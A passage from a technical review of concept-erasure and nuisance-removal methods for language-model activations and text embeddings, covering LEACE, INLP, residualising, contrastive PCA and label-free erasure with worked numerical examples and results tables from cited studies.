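In two other datasets, the property that competed with the target was already part of the content, not inserted. LIAR contains political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, almost every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components instead of relying on the first. In a set of online comments, most methods' answers matched the toxicity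 labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. Unlike the mention of Alice in a prompt, the politics in a political statement can't be deleted without changing the claim.

Some of these methods learned from labelled examples of an easier task, and they had the same difficulty. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of this work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) conclude that no technique they tried performs reliably well.

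Methods that don't use activations can also depend on prominent concepts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that are consistent and predictable from one another according to the model. In one test, the "better" poem in each pair was whichever mentioned the sun. The method did no better than random guessing with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't single out the sun. Removing a distractor wouldn't help in such a case, since the analyst's definition of the target is arbitrary relative to what the model has learned.

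*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* also tests Cluster-Norm, which did not appreciably improve either PCA or CCS on the maths problems with the professor's opinion. The test covers only one distractor in one model, but it is more realistic than a test with random words.

One possible reason is that the professor's opinion has a small effect on the averages. "Banana" was the last word of the text, so it probably dominated the averages and formed obvious clusters. The professor's opinion is a number matching one of two solutions, and both the number and the solutions change from problem to problem. Pairs in which the professor favours the first solution may therefore have little else in common. In the numerical model, this would correspond to a small k and a large joint effect. Cluster-Norm can't remove a distractor if its clusters don't divide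 the pairs by that distractor.

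## Erasing topic and format directions when labels exist

Cluster-Norm uses clustering to estimate which pairs share a distractor. An analyst who knows each text's topic or format can remove its effect directly, without pairs. Four common methods are subtracting group means, residualising, projecting out a direction, and linear erasure. The first two require a label for every text in the analysis. The last two use labels only to fit a fixed transformation, which also works on unlabelled texts.

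### Subtracting group means and residualising

To subtract group means, the analyst averages the activations of all texts with the same label and subtracts that average from each of them. In the numerical model, the mean is m + 3t for legal texts and m − 3t for recipes, so every text keeps only

2b f + s v + noise

The variance along t falls to 0.25 and format becomes the first component, as when the analyst keeps only legal texts. Center PCA is the special case in which each group is a pair. Subtracting the mean of n texts also removes about 1/n of all the other variance within the group, so small groups lose more of it. A text alone in its group becomes zero.

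Residualising means predicting each coordinate of the activation from the nuisance labels by least squares, then subtracting the prediction. With a single categorical label, the prediction is the group mean, so residualising is the same as subtracting group means. It is more useful when there are several labels. Suppose most legal texts are bulleted lists and most recipes are prose. Subtracting the topic means and then the format means would leave a small difference between topics, because the second subtraction moves the topic means apart again. Regressing on both labels together removes the differences between topics and between formats.

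Residualising can also handle numerical properties such as length. The first token's contribution to the average of n tokens is proportional to 1/n, so regressing on 1/n would remove this effect, whereas regressing on n would leave some of it.

An additive regression removes the separate effects of topic and format but misses interactions, such as a bulleted list changing the activations for legal texts more than for recipes. Subtracting the mean of each combination of topic and format removes the interactions too, but requires enough texts to estimate every mean. With fifty topics and ten formats, there are 500 means per coordinate, compared with 59 regression coefficients.

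Both operations fail when new texts have no labels. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that hospitals sharing embeddings of medical images face this problem, because regression requires the sensitive attribute for every image they release.

### Projecting out a direction

To project out a unit vector u, the analyst replaces each activation h with h − (u · h) u, where u · h is the position of h along u. Every activation then has position zero along u, so no variance remains in that direction. Whether this also removes topic depends on how the analyst chose u.

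Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is b, the format, and the second is b + a, the format plus the topic. The mean activations of the two topics are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference between them points along the second coordinate. Projecting out that direction gives (b, 0), which contains no information about topic.

A classifier trained to identify topic would use a different direction, the second coordinate minus the first, because (b + a) − b = a. Projecting out this direction leaves b + a/2 in both coordinates. That value is 1.5 or −0.5 for legal texts and 0.5 or −1.5 for recipes, so a cutoff at −1 still sorts 75% of the texts correctly.

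*Null It Out* (2020) describes this problem and proposes iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the predecessor of the method explained next. INLP trains a classifier, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats with a new classifier. The repeated projections can remove much more than the label. In the example, the second round removes the only direction left, which also erases format.

The mean difference is usually a better choice. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that projecting it out of word embeddings once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. With more than two groups, the analyst projects out every direction in which the group means differ. There are at most k − 1 such directions for k groups.

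### LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which removes the differences between group means while changing the activations as little as possible. They call activations linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

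Belrose et al. prove that activations are linearly guarded exactly when all groups have the same mean, or equivalently when every coordinate has zero covariance with every label. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. The predictor gives the same output at every group's mean, so it can't do better than a constant. Subtracting each group's mean from its activations therefore also guards the label on the texts used to compute the means.

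LEACE considers all maps that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant vector. Let y be a list with a 1 for the text's own category and a 0 for each of the others. Among these maps, LEACE is the one that minimises

E‖r(h) − h‖² subject to Cov(r(h), y) = 0

The solution has a closed form, so it requires no iterative training:

r(h) = h − W⁺ Q W (h − m)

The formula works as follows, with a plus sign marking the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists:

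1. Subtract the overall mean m.
2. Multiply by W = (Σ^½)⁺, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is called whitening. It gives every direction in which the data vary a variance of one and removes the correlations between them.
3. Multiply by Q, which keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies in directions correlated with the label. If C is the matrix of covariances between activations and labels, these directions are the columns of WC, and Q = (WC)(WC)⁺.
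4. Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from the original activation.

For a label with two values, the formula is easier to interpret. Let δ be the difference between the two group means, and let λ = Σ⁻¹δ. Then

r(h) = h − [λ · (h − m) / (λ · δ)] δ

Apart from its scale, λ · (h − m) is the least-squares prediction of the label from the activation. LEACE therefore estimates the label and subtracts the corresponding multiple of the mean difference. Residualising also subtracts a multiple of the mean difference, but it uses the true label, so it needs a label for every text.

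In the two-coordinate example, δ is (0, 2) and λ is proportional to (−1, 1). The label estimate is exactly a, so LEACE subtracts a from the second coordinate and leaves (b, b). Belrose and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that an orthogonal projection, which deletes the second coordinate, changes the data twice as much.

| Operation | Result for (b, b + a) | Average squared change | Topic accuracy of the best linear cutoff | Needs labels for new texts |
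|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract topic means | (b, b) | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Project out the mean difference | (b, 0) | 2 | 50% | No |
| Project out a classifier's direction | (b + a/2, b + a/2) | 0.5 | 75% | No |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% | No |
| LEACE | (b, b) | 1 | 50% | No |

INLP can be just as wasteful on real data. Belrose and colleagues tried to erase information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds and still left enough information for a classifier to do better than always guessing the most common tag.

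### Applying LEACE to the numerical model

With topic labels, the mean difference in the numerical model is 6t. Position along t is uncorrelated with position along any perpendicular direction, so whitening only rescales t and doesn't turn it. LEACE becomes

r(h) = h − [t · (h − m)] t

The variance is now 0 along t, 4.25 along f and 1.25 along v, which makes format the first component. If the analyst also supplies format labels, LEACE removes f. The target concept then becomes the first component, and k-means with two clusters splits the texts by truth.

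LEACE changes the activations slightly more than subtracting group means does (an average squared change of 9.25 rather than 9) because it also removes the noise along t. Belrose and colleagues prove that the least-squares residual is the smallest change that removes the covariance with the label, so residualising seems the better choice when every text has a label.

Label errors can reverse this. Suppose that 5% of the topic labels are wrong at random. Residualising subtracts the cooking mean from a legal text labelled as cooking, which leaves that text 5.7 units out along t. Over the whole dataset, the variance along t is then

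36 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.25 = 1.96

This is more than the 1.25 along v, so topic would still rank ahead of the target concept. An error rate of about 3% is enough to cause this. Given enough texts, LEACE avoids the problem because random errors shrink the estimated mean difference from 6t to 5.4t but don't change its direction, and the formula depends only on that direction.

"Enough texts" means many more texts than coordinates. With fewer texts than coordinates, some linear function of the activations will usually predict every label perfectly, even the incorrect labels. LEACE then gives the same result as residualising on those texts, label errors included, and its label estimates for new texts would be unreliable.

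### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee holds on the texts used for fitting, but He et al. point out that it doesn't automatically extend to new data, because the means and covariances are only estimates. Kiepura et al. measured the effect by fitting LEACE on one part of a collection and training new linear classifiers on the rest. The classifiers still identified the language of Swiss court case summaries with an AUROC of 0.577 and the source of US Supreme Court case summaries with an AUROC of 0.615. Both scores are fairly close to chance, but they show that the erasure was not perfect.

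A linear rule can sometimes still distinguish topics after erasure has made their means equal. Suppose that all legal texts lie at 0 along some direction, while two thirds of recipes lie at −1 and one third at 2. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss would give the same prediction for every text. Yet a cutoff at −0.5 sorts 83% of the texts correctly if the groups are equally large. Nonlinear classifiers may recover even more from such differences in how the groups are distributed.

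LEACE can also remove too much when there are many categories. In a finite sample, the means of 200 sources usually differ in 199 directions even if the sources hardly affect the activations, and LEACE removes all of them. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the label is a vector with as many coordinates as the data. The covariances between the label and the data are small, but the only map that removes them all sends every data point to zero. An analyst with many small categories should therefore merge similar ones before applying LEACE.

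### Tests on document embeddings

Fan and colleagues tested whether LEACE makes k-means clusters follow subject matter, using ten embedding models and their collection of news articles, bill summaries and executive orders. They erased each text's source from the embeddings and ran k-means with 21 clusters, one for each policy category. They scored the clusters by purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their cluster.

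| Model | Bills and news, before → after | Orders and news, before → after | All three sources, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.346 → 0.507 | 0.329 → 0.463 | 0.269 → 0.411 |
| GIST-small | 0.380 → 0.549 | 0.421 → 0.515 | 0.330 → 0.483 |
| E5-small | 0.260 → 0.414 | 0.289 → 0.290 | 0.237 → 0.356 |
| E5-large | 0.224 → 0.373 | 0.273 → 0.283 | 0.211 → 0.297 |

Purity rose for every model on every combination of sources, which is strong evidence that source had been distorting the clusters. The gain was negligible for E5-small on orders and news, and Fan and colleagues suggest that the multilingual models may represent the source less distinctly in that combination. Even in the best result, a purity of 0.549, almost half the texts were in a cluster where another category was more common, so policy area was still not the only influence on the clusters after the source was removed.

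The effect on retrieval was larger. Using Swiss court summaries in German and Italian, Fan and colleagues measured how often a summary's nearest neighbour was the summary of the same case in the other language (Recall@1). Erasing language raised Recall@1 from 0.18 to 0.83 for E5-large. Before erasure, summaries of different cases in the same language were often closer together than two versions of the same case. For MiniLM, Recall@1 rose only from 0.003 to 0.023, probably because this model represents German and Italian text too poorly for the versions to match even after erasure.

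Erasure helped most where the nuisance accounted for the most variance. Across the datasets of paired documents, the share of variance in the first principal component had a correlation of 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1. After LEACE, the German and French summaries no longer formed separate groups in the PCA plot.

Erasure might also damage information that other tasks need. Fan and colleagues tested this with two erasers, one fitted on bills and newspapers and the other on two sources of Supreme Court summaries. They applied both erasers to two models and measured performance on unrelated benchmarks for legal retrieval, news retrieval and sentence similarity. Average performance did not fall. This result is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding, because an eraser for two sources removes only one direction out of several hundred, and a task would suffer only if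 it depended on that direction.

LEACE doesn't always help. When Fan and colleagues erased the source from pairs of English news articles, retrieval did not improve. The articles came from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of texts each. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that, in models that match images to captions, LEACE reduced a language classifier's accuracy from at least 99% to chance but changed image-to-text retrieval by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Removing the same number of random directions had a similar effect, so the language directions evidently weren't limiting retrieval.

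Fan and colleagues assume that content and confounder are uncorrelated. This assumption is easy to satisfy with translations of the same cases, but less plausible for newspapers and bills, which may cover the policy areas in different proportions. If so, LEACE may have removed some content along with the source, but the higher purity suggests that the benefit outweighed any such loss in these collections.

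### Tests on internal activations

Fan and colleagues' results are for document embeddings, which come from models trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They don't show that LEACE would improve clusters of a generative language model's internal activations. Nobody appears to have published the same test on internal activations, with k-means clusters scored against known categories before and after erasure.

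The closest experiment is in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*. The researchers used LEACE to remove language from sentence-level activations of Llama3.1-8B, gemma3-4b and Qwen3-4B. They computed these by averaging over each sentence's tokens, with more weight on later ones. They fitted LEACE on 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages and tested it on a separate set of translated sentences. After erasure, sentences in the 12 languages mixed together in PCA plots. In Llama3.1-8B, translations of the same sentence also became more similar to each other than different sentences in the same language were, which is what an analyst studying content would want.

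Sentences in six languages left out of the fitting still clustered somewhat by language. An eraser fitted on some topics or templates may likewise fail to remove others. The evidence on clustering is only visual. Using translations kept content independent of language, as LEACE ideally requires.

When LEACE is fitted on averaged activations, its guarantee covers only the averages. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) explains that erasing each token's activation and then averaging gives the same vector as averaging first and then erasing. The guarantee for the averages therefore holds in either order, but the label can still be predicted from single tokens. An analyst who wants to cluster tokens should fit LEACE on tokens.

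LEACE also seems to damage language models less than orthogonal projection does. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of seven models and measured the models' text prediction loss in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method that projects out the mean differences without whitening. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the projection method also lacked LEACE's constant term, but the ordering was the same in all seven models.

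Whitening also has a drawback, because it means LEACE can make some activations longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In early experiments, this caused activations at certain layers to grow without limit, so Belrose and colleagues had to blend LEACE with the orthogonal projection. The problem arose when they fed erased activations back into the model, so it matters less to an analyst who only runs PCA on stored activations.

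Checking an erasure with a classifier trained beforehand can be misleading, because the projection may have removed only the directions that classifier used. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) estimated language directions in four models from translated competition maths problems, then projected them out of last-token activations from a different set of maths problems in 11 languages. In three of the models, at the layers they singled out, removing ten directions reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained before the projection to between 24% and 36%. But a classifier trained after the projection always identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy.

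However, PCA may not return the nuisance as a leading component even if a classifier can still predict it. Suppose the analyst multiplies each centred activation's position along t by 0.1 in the numerical model. Topic is as easy to classify as before, because the noise along t shrinks by the same factor. But the variance along t falls to 0.0925, the smallest of any direction, so topic becomes the last component. The nuisance's effect on PCA and k-means depends on how much variance it still causes.

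Punglia and colleagues measured how much of the difference between two translations of a problem lay within the ten directions. With directions estimated from each language's mean, the share was 24% to 45% of the difference's squared length at the layers where it was lowest. Some of the remainder must come from the wording of individual problems, which wouldn't form language clusters. To separate this from remaining language differences that would, an analyst can compute the share of each leading component's variance that lies between the nuisance groups after erasure.

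## Removing nuisance variance without labels

LEACE and residualising only work if someone has recorded each text's topic, format or source. Often these labels are missing, for instance when someone merges older collections without recording where each text came from. The analyst then has to infer which directions are nuisance, and can do so from the variance of the data, a second set of texts that lacks the target concept, or the clusters an algorithm finds.

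### Dropping the leading components

The simplest approach is to run PCA, assume that the first few components are nuisance, and delete them. If u₁ to u_q are the first q components, each activation becomes

r(h) = h − [u₁ · (h − m)] u₁ − ... − [u_q · (h − m)] u_q

In the numerical model, deleting the first principal component removes topic and leaves format as the new first component. Deleting the first two leaves the target concept first, the same result LEACE gives with labels for both topic and format. Deleting three removes the target concept too. The component variances are 9.25, 4.25, 1.25, and then 0.25 for the rest, which doesn't show that two is the right number to delete. An analyst who deleted every component above the noise level of 0.25 would delete the target.

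This method assumes that every important nuisance varies more than the target and that PCA gives each its own component. If a nuisance and the target vary about equally, a component can mix them, and deleting it removes part of each. Correlation between them causes the same problem by tilting the first component towards the target, as in the earlier example where most true texts were legal.

Kiepura and colleagues recount that researchers improved sentence embeddings in 2017, and others improved word embeddings in 2018, by deleting leading components. Both groups wanted better embeddings in general and weren't targeting a particular nuisance, so their success doesn't show that the leading components of a given dataset are the ones an analyst wants to remove.

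### Contrastive PCA

A second dataset can supply the missing information. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, use a background dataset that varies in the same uninteresting ways as the target dataset but doesn't contain the pattern of interest. Let C_X be the covariance matrix of the target data and C_Y that of the background. Contrastive PCA finds the unit direction w that maximises

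wᵀ(C_X − αC_Y)w

Contrastive PCA finds the unit vector w that maximizes the variance along w in the target data minus α times the variance along w in the background data. The solution is the leading eigenvector of C_X − αC_Y, where C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the target and background data, so it takes about as long to compute as ordinary PCA. When α is 0, the method is ordinary PCA. As α grows, it increasingly avoids directions in which the background varies.

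In the numerical model, suppose the analyst has an unlabelled mixture of true and false texts, and a background set of legal texts and recipes from carefully edited reference books. The background has the same mix of topics and formats as the mixture, but all its texts are true, so its variance is 9.25 along t, 4.25 along f and only 0.25 along v. The table gives the value that contrastive PCA maximises.

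| α | Topic (t) | Format (f) | Target concept (v) | Any noise direction | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.25 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | Topic |
| 0.5 | 4.63 | 2.13 | 1.13 | 0.13 | Topic |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Target concept |
| 2 | −9.25 | −4.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Target concept |

Any α above 8/9 gives the target concept, and the analyst doesn't have to specify the nuisances. But the background must vary as much as the target data in each nuisance, or α must be larger to compensate. If 80% of the background texts were legal, the background variance along t would be only 6.01. With α at 1, topic would still rank first, with a score of 3.24. The analyst would need an α above about 1.4 to find the target concept.

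The target concept must also vary less in the background than in the target data. If 10% of the background texts were false, any α between about 0.93 and 2.8 would still work. If half were false, as in the target data, no value of α would work, because the two covariance matrices would be identical.

Abid and colleagues demonstrated the method on 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones superimposed on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA picked out features of the grass and left the digits mixed together. With other grass photographs as the background and α set to 2, the digits formed two clusters. The background doesn't have to match exactly, since an earlier version of the paper, *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), reports similar results with photographs of bikes or sky. The method also separated mice with and without Down syndrome by their protein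 levels, using untreated mice as the background. None of these tests involved a language model, but the algebra applies to any set of vectors.

Choosing α is difficult. *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains that α = 1 often fails even with a well-matched background, because estimates of large variances have large errors. For Gaussian data, the standard error of an estimated variance is the variance times √(2/n), where n is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the estimate for a nuisance with a variance of 100 has a standard error of about 4.5. Subtracting one such estimate from another can easily leave a remainder larger than the contribution of a concept with a variance of 1. Raising α above 1 counteracts this only if the increase is the right size. In one of the paper's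 simulations, α = 2.6 gave the correct answer, while 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

A wrong α can also produce convincing clusters. De Oliveira and colleagues applied contrastive PCA to photographs of happy and angry faces, with neutral photographs of the same people as the background. The algorithm's procedure for finding candidate values of α returned 0.2 and 1.7. The components separated the two expressions at 1.7. At 0.2, the faces formed two cleaner clusters, but these followed skin colour, which varied equally in both datasets. An analyst without labels could easily have chosen 0.2. Abid and colleagues say that patterns found this way need separate validation.

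De Oliveira and colleagues avoid α by maximising a ratio, such as the variance in the target data divided by the variance in the background. In the numerical model, this ratio is 5 along v and 1 in every other direction. With the background that was 80% legal, the ratio along t rises only to 1.5, so v still ranks first. *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II* (Jackson, Carilli and Pachter, 2026) treats contrastive methods in general as problems of this form. Schouten and Bloem's method for contrast pairs also ranks directions by a ratio, but uses the analyst's pairs instead of a background dataset.

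The ratio is unstable in directions where the denominator is close to zero. Such directions always exist when there are fewer texts than coordinates, and the published software excludes them. Since activations have thousands of coordinates, the analyst needs a very large background set or risks excluding the direction that matters.

### Neutral text in a study of emotion

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used background data more simply, to clean directions they had already found. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". They proceeded as follows:

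1. They had the model write 12 short stories for every combination of emotion and topic. With 100 topics, this gives 205,200 stories.
2. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged these activations over all the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the mean across emotions. The result is one vector per emotion.
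4. They collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, ran PCA on them, and kept the leading components that together explained 50% of the variance.
5. They projected these components out of every emotion vector.

Step 3 already removes the additive effect of topic, because every emotion has the same 100 topics in equal numbers. It doesn't remove the effects of other properties that vary with emotion. If the angry stories contain more dialogue than the others, the vector for anger will partly point towards dialogue.

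Even a small error of this kind matters when the analyst uses the vector to read new texts. Suppose the estimated truth direction in the numerical model is v + 0.2t. The projection of a centred activation onto it is s + 0.6a plus noise, so topic has more than half as much influence as truth. Projecting out t leaves v, and the reading no longer depends on topic.

The projection assumes that the main components of neutral text contain only nuisance variance. The neutral text must therefore vary in the same nuisances as the stories and contain no hidden variation in emotion. If the model uses some of the same directions for emotion and for ordinary content, the projection also removes part of the emotion signal.

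The 50% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Without noise, topic alone would account for 69% of the variance of neutral texts in the numerical model, so the rule would remove topic and leave format. With noise in 1,000 coordinates, topic and format together account for only about 5%. The rule would then also delete about 470 noise directions, and v would lose nearly half its squared length on average. Averaging over many tokens reduces the noise, so real losses should be smaller, but they depend on the model and the texts.

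Sofroniew and colleagues say in a footnote that the projection smoothed some token-to-token fluctuations, and that their qualitative findings hold for the unprojected vectors too. This fits the algebra, since balancing the topics had already removed much of the nuisance variance. We can't tell from the footnote how much the projection changed.

### Replications of the emotion study

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured how much the projection changes the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. He generated another 205,200 stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and followed the original steps as closely as he could. The projection removed 18% of the vectors' total squared length. The cleaned vectors therefore have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 with the raw ones, a noticeable but not drastic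 change.

The original neutral transcripts are not public, so Hollowell generated 500 neutral dialogues between a person and an AI system from the published prompt. The emotion texts are stories, so the main components of the dialogues may miss some of the variation in format that is specific to fiction.

Hollowell ran PCA on the 171 cleaned vectors. The first component explained 26.7% of their variance, compared with about 27% in the original study. Its correlation with human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness was 0.72, compared with 0.81 originally. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports best correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller open models. These replications support the overall result but don't show how much the projection contributed. *Gemotions*, an informal replication in a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, also applied the projection without comparing raw and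 projected vectors.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) directly compared emotion vectors with and without the neutral components. They computed vectors for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models, using 7,417 labelled online comments instead of generated stories, and estimated the neutral components from another 12,810 comments with the same 50% threshold. Removing these components made the vectors better at recognising emotions in new texts, and aligned the contrast between positive and negative emotions more closely with a separately estimated sentiment direction. But it didn't consistently help classifiers predict sentiment from the eight emotion scores.

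Real comments don't have topics balanced across emotions, so the projection had more nuisance variance to remove than in the original study, which could explain why it helped. However, Khan and colleagues chose the layer by how well the projected vectors recognised emotions, which favours those vectors on that test. The mixed results for sentiment are a better guide because they didn't use sentiment to choose the layer. These results suggest that the projection can remove useful information as well as nuisance variance.

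### Clusters as stand-in labels

Without a background set, the analyst can cluster the activations and treat each text's cluster as its nuisance label. Cluster-Norm similarly uses clusters to normalise contrast pairs. Kiepura and colleagues used the cluster labels in LEACE, which removes every direction in which the cluster means differ.

This works if the most distinct groups in the data are nuisance groups. In the numerical model, LEACE removes t when k-means uses two clusters. With three or four, it removes both t and f, which leaves the target concept as the largest source of variance. But a fifth cluster splits one group of texts by truth. The cluster means then also differ along v, so LEACE deletes the target completely, which is as harmful as deleting one principal component too many.

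Kiepura and colleagues chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when texts lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest. The score measures how distinct the clusters are but not what they represent.

### How well label-free erasure works

Kiepura and colleagues compared three label-free methods with LEACE fitted on the true labels. One of the three deleted the first principal component, and another used k-means clusters as labels. The comparison used embeddings from ten models and six collections of documents, in which the nuisance was either language or source.

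The third used the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has its own direction in the embedding space. Kiepura and colleagues selected the 32 features that best predicted a text's k-means cluster, then used LEACE to remove everything correlated with a text's position along those directions.

They generally fitted each method on half the documents and tested it on the rest. To measure leakage, they computed the AUROC of new linear classifiers trained to identify the language or source. To measure usefulness, they checked how often a document's counterpart in another language or source was among its ten nearest neighbours (Recall@10). For the collection of bills, executive orders and news, they measured the purity of k-means clusters by policy area. Each cell in the table gives leakage followed by usefulness for their main model, the multilingual E5-small.

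| Collection | No erasure | First component deleted | k-means labels | Autoencoder features | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News in four languages | 1.000 / 0.597 | 0.927 / 0.811 | 0.797 / 0.814 | 0.699 / 0.811 | 0.649 / 0.877 |
| Swiss court cases in three languages | 0.999 / 0.492 | 0.906 / 0.897 | 0.577 / 0.969 | 0.615 / 0.916 | 0.577 / 0.969 |
| Swiss laws in three languages | 1.000 / 0.784 | 0.911 / 0.950 | 0.644 / 0.981 | 0.672 / 0.938 | 0.644 / 0.981 |
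| US Supreme Court summaries from three sources | 0.999 / 0.626 | 0.882 / 0.721 | 0.699 / 0.787 | 0.727 / 0.770 | 0.615 / 0.800 |
| Bills, orders and news | 1.000 / 0.242 | 0.892 / 0.318 | 0.879 / 0.320 | 0.713 / 0.263 | 0.658 / 0.352 |
| Bills and tweets | 1.000 / – | 0.678 / – | 0.612 / – | 0.653 / – | 0.609 / – |

In both Swiss collections, erasure with k-means clusters matched erasure with language labels to three decimal places. The clusters reproduced the languages almost perfectly, so LEACE was using nearly the same labels in both cases. All three label-free methods also improved usefulness in every collection where the researchers could measure it. These results are strong evidence for trying k-means on a multilingual corpus that has no language labels.

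### Too few directions or the wrong ones

Deleting only the first component did poorly on the Swiss court cases because it removed too few directions, although PCA had found the right ones. The means of three languages form a triangle, which spans two directions, and the first component covers only one of them. When Kiepura and colleagues deleted two components, leakage fell from 0.906 to 0.634 and Recall@10 rose from 0.897 to 0.968. Together, those two components contained 99% of the space in which the means differ.

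A method can also remove the wrong directions. Kiepura and colleagues compared two embedding models, E5-small and MiniLM, on Supreme Court summaries from two sources. For both models, the silhouette score correctly favoured two clusters. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, to measure how well the clusters matched the sources.

| Embedding model | Match between clusters and sources | Share of the source difference captured by the first component |
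|---|---|---|
| E5-small | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MiniLM | Near 0 | 0.05 |

For three sources, deleting the first component left MiniLM's leakage unchanged at 0.986. Using the true labels reduced it to 0.611, so the source information could be removed, but the method without labels had failed to find it. Something other than source, probably the subject of the cases, varied most in MiniLM's embeddings. Deleting one more component or adding a cluster may not help, because the source difference could lie in a much later component.

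Across all ten models tested, the success of k-means erasure depended heavily on the embedding. For German and French court cases, the clusters matched the languages almost perfectly in every model, and erasure raised Recall@10 by 0.235 on average. For the two-source Supreme Court summaries, the clusters matched the sources well only in the three E5 models. In the other seven, the match was at most 0.01 and leakage hardly changed. Even language can be hard to find. With Nomic-v2, k-means erasure had no effect on leakage in the Swiss laws.

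Kiepura and colleagues needed the true labels to tell these two problems apart, and they say that how to choose a method and its strength without labels remains unsolved. Reading a few dozen texts from each cluster is a partial solution, and takes far less work than labelling the whole collection. If one cluster contains only Wikipedia summaries, for example, it clearly reflects the type of text. But this check won't reveal nuisance variance that doesn't line up with any cluster.

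### Does the sparse autoencoder find anything special?

In several collections, the autoencoder method left less leakage than the other two label-free methods. This may be because its features identify the nuisance better, or because it removes 32 directions, whereas deleting the first component removes one and k-means removes one fewer than the number of clusters.

To separate these explanations, Kiepura and colleagues compared the autoencoder method with a PCA deletion of the same size. They measured size by displacement, which is the average squared change to the embeddings divided by their total variance. The autoencoder method had a displacement of 0.30 to 0.42, and PCA had to delete 18 to 23 components to match it.

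| Collection | Leakage, autoencoder | Leakage, matched PCA | Usefulness, autoencoder | Usefulness, matched PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court cases | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.914 | 0.882 |
| Supreme Court summaries | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| News in four languages | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Bills, orders and news | 0.713 | 0.687 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
| Swiss laws | 0.674 | 0.665 | 0.939 | 0.926 |
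| Supreme Court summaries, MiniLM | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.735 |

PCA left less leakage in every case, although the difference for the multilingual news was within the margin of error. The autoencoder's apparent advantage therefore came mostly from removing more of the embedding. But the autoencoder preserved usefulness better in three collections, so its directions may be somewhat more selective.

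The choice of autoencoder features mattered little. On the Swiss court cases, 32 random autoencoder features gave a leakage of 0.630, compared with 0.616 for the selected ones. Selecting features with the true labels reduced leakage by at most 0.005 in the two collections tested. Random directions that didn't come from the autoencoder were much worse, at 0.819.

The method used to remove the features mattered far more. Projecting out the 32 feature directions left leakage at 0.998. The same problem arose in the two-coordinate example when the analyst projected out a classifier's direction instead of the mean difference. Multiplying the classifier's direction by the covariance matrix gives the direction of the mean difference. LEACE likewise removes the feature directions multiplied by the covariance matrix. When Kiepura and colleagues projected out those multiplied directions, leakage fell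 to 0.616, the same as with LEACE. A feature can therefore detect a nuisance well even if its direction is not the one an analyst should remove.

### The cost of removing more

Large deletions can remove the information the analyst is looking for. In the collection of bills, orders and news, deleting the first component raised cluster purity from 0.242 to 0.318, but the matched PCA deletion, which removed 20 or 21 components, lowered it to 0.215, below the original score. Some of those components must have carried information about policy area. When Kiepura and colleagues applied the autoencoder and matched PCA transformations to five unrelated legal retrieval tasks, average scores also fell slightly, by 0.006 to 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1.

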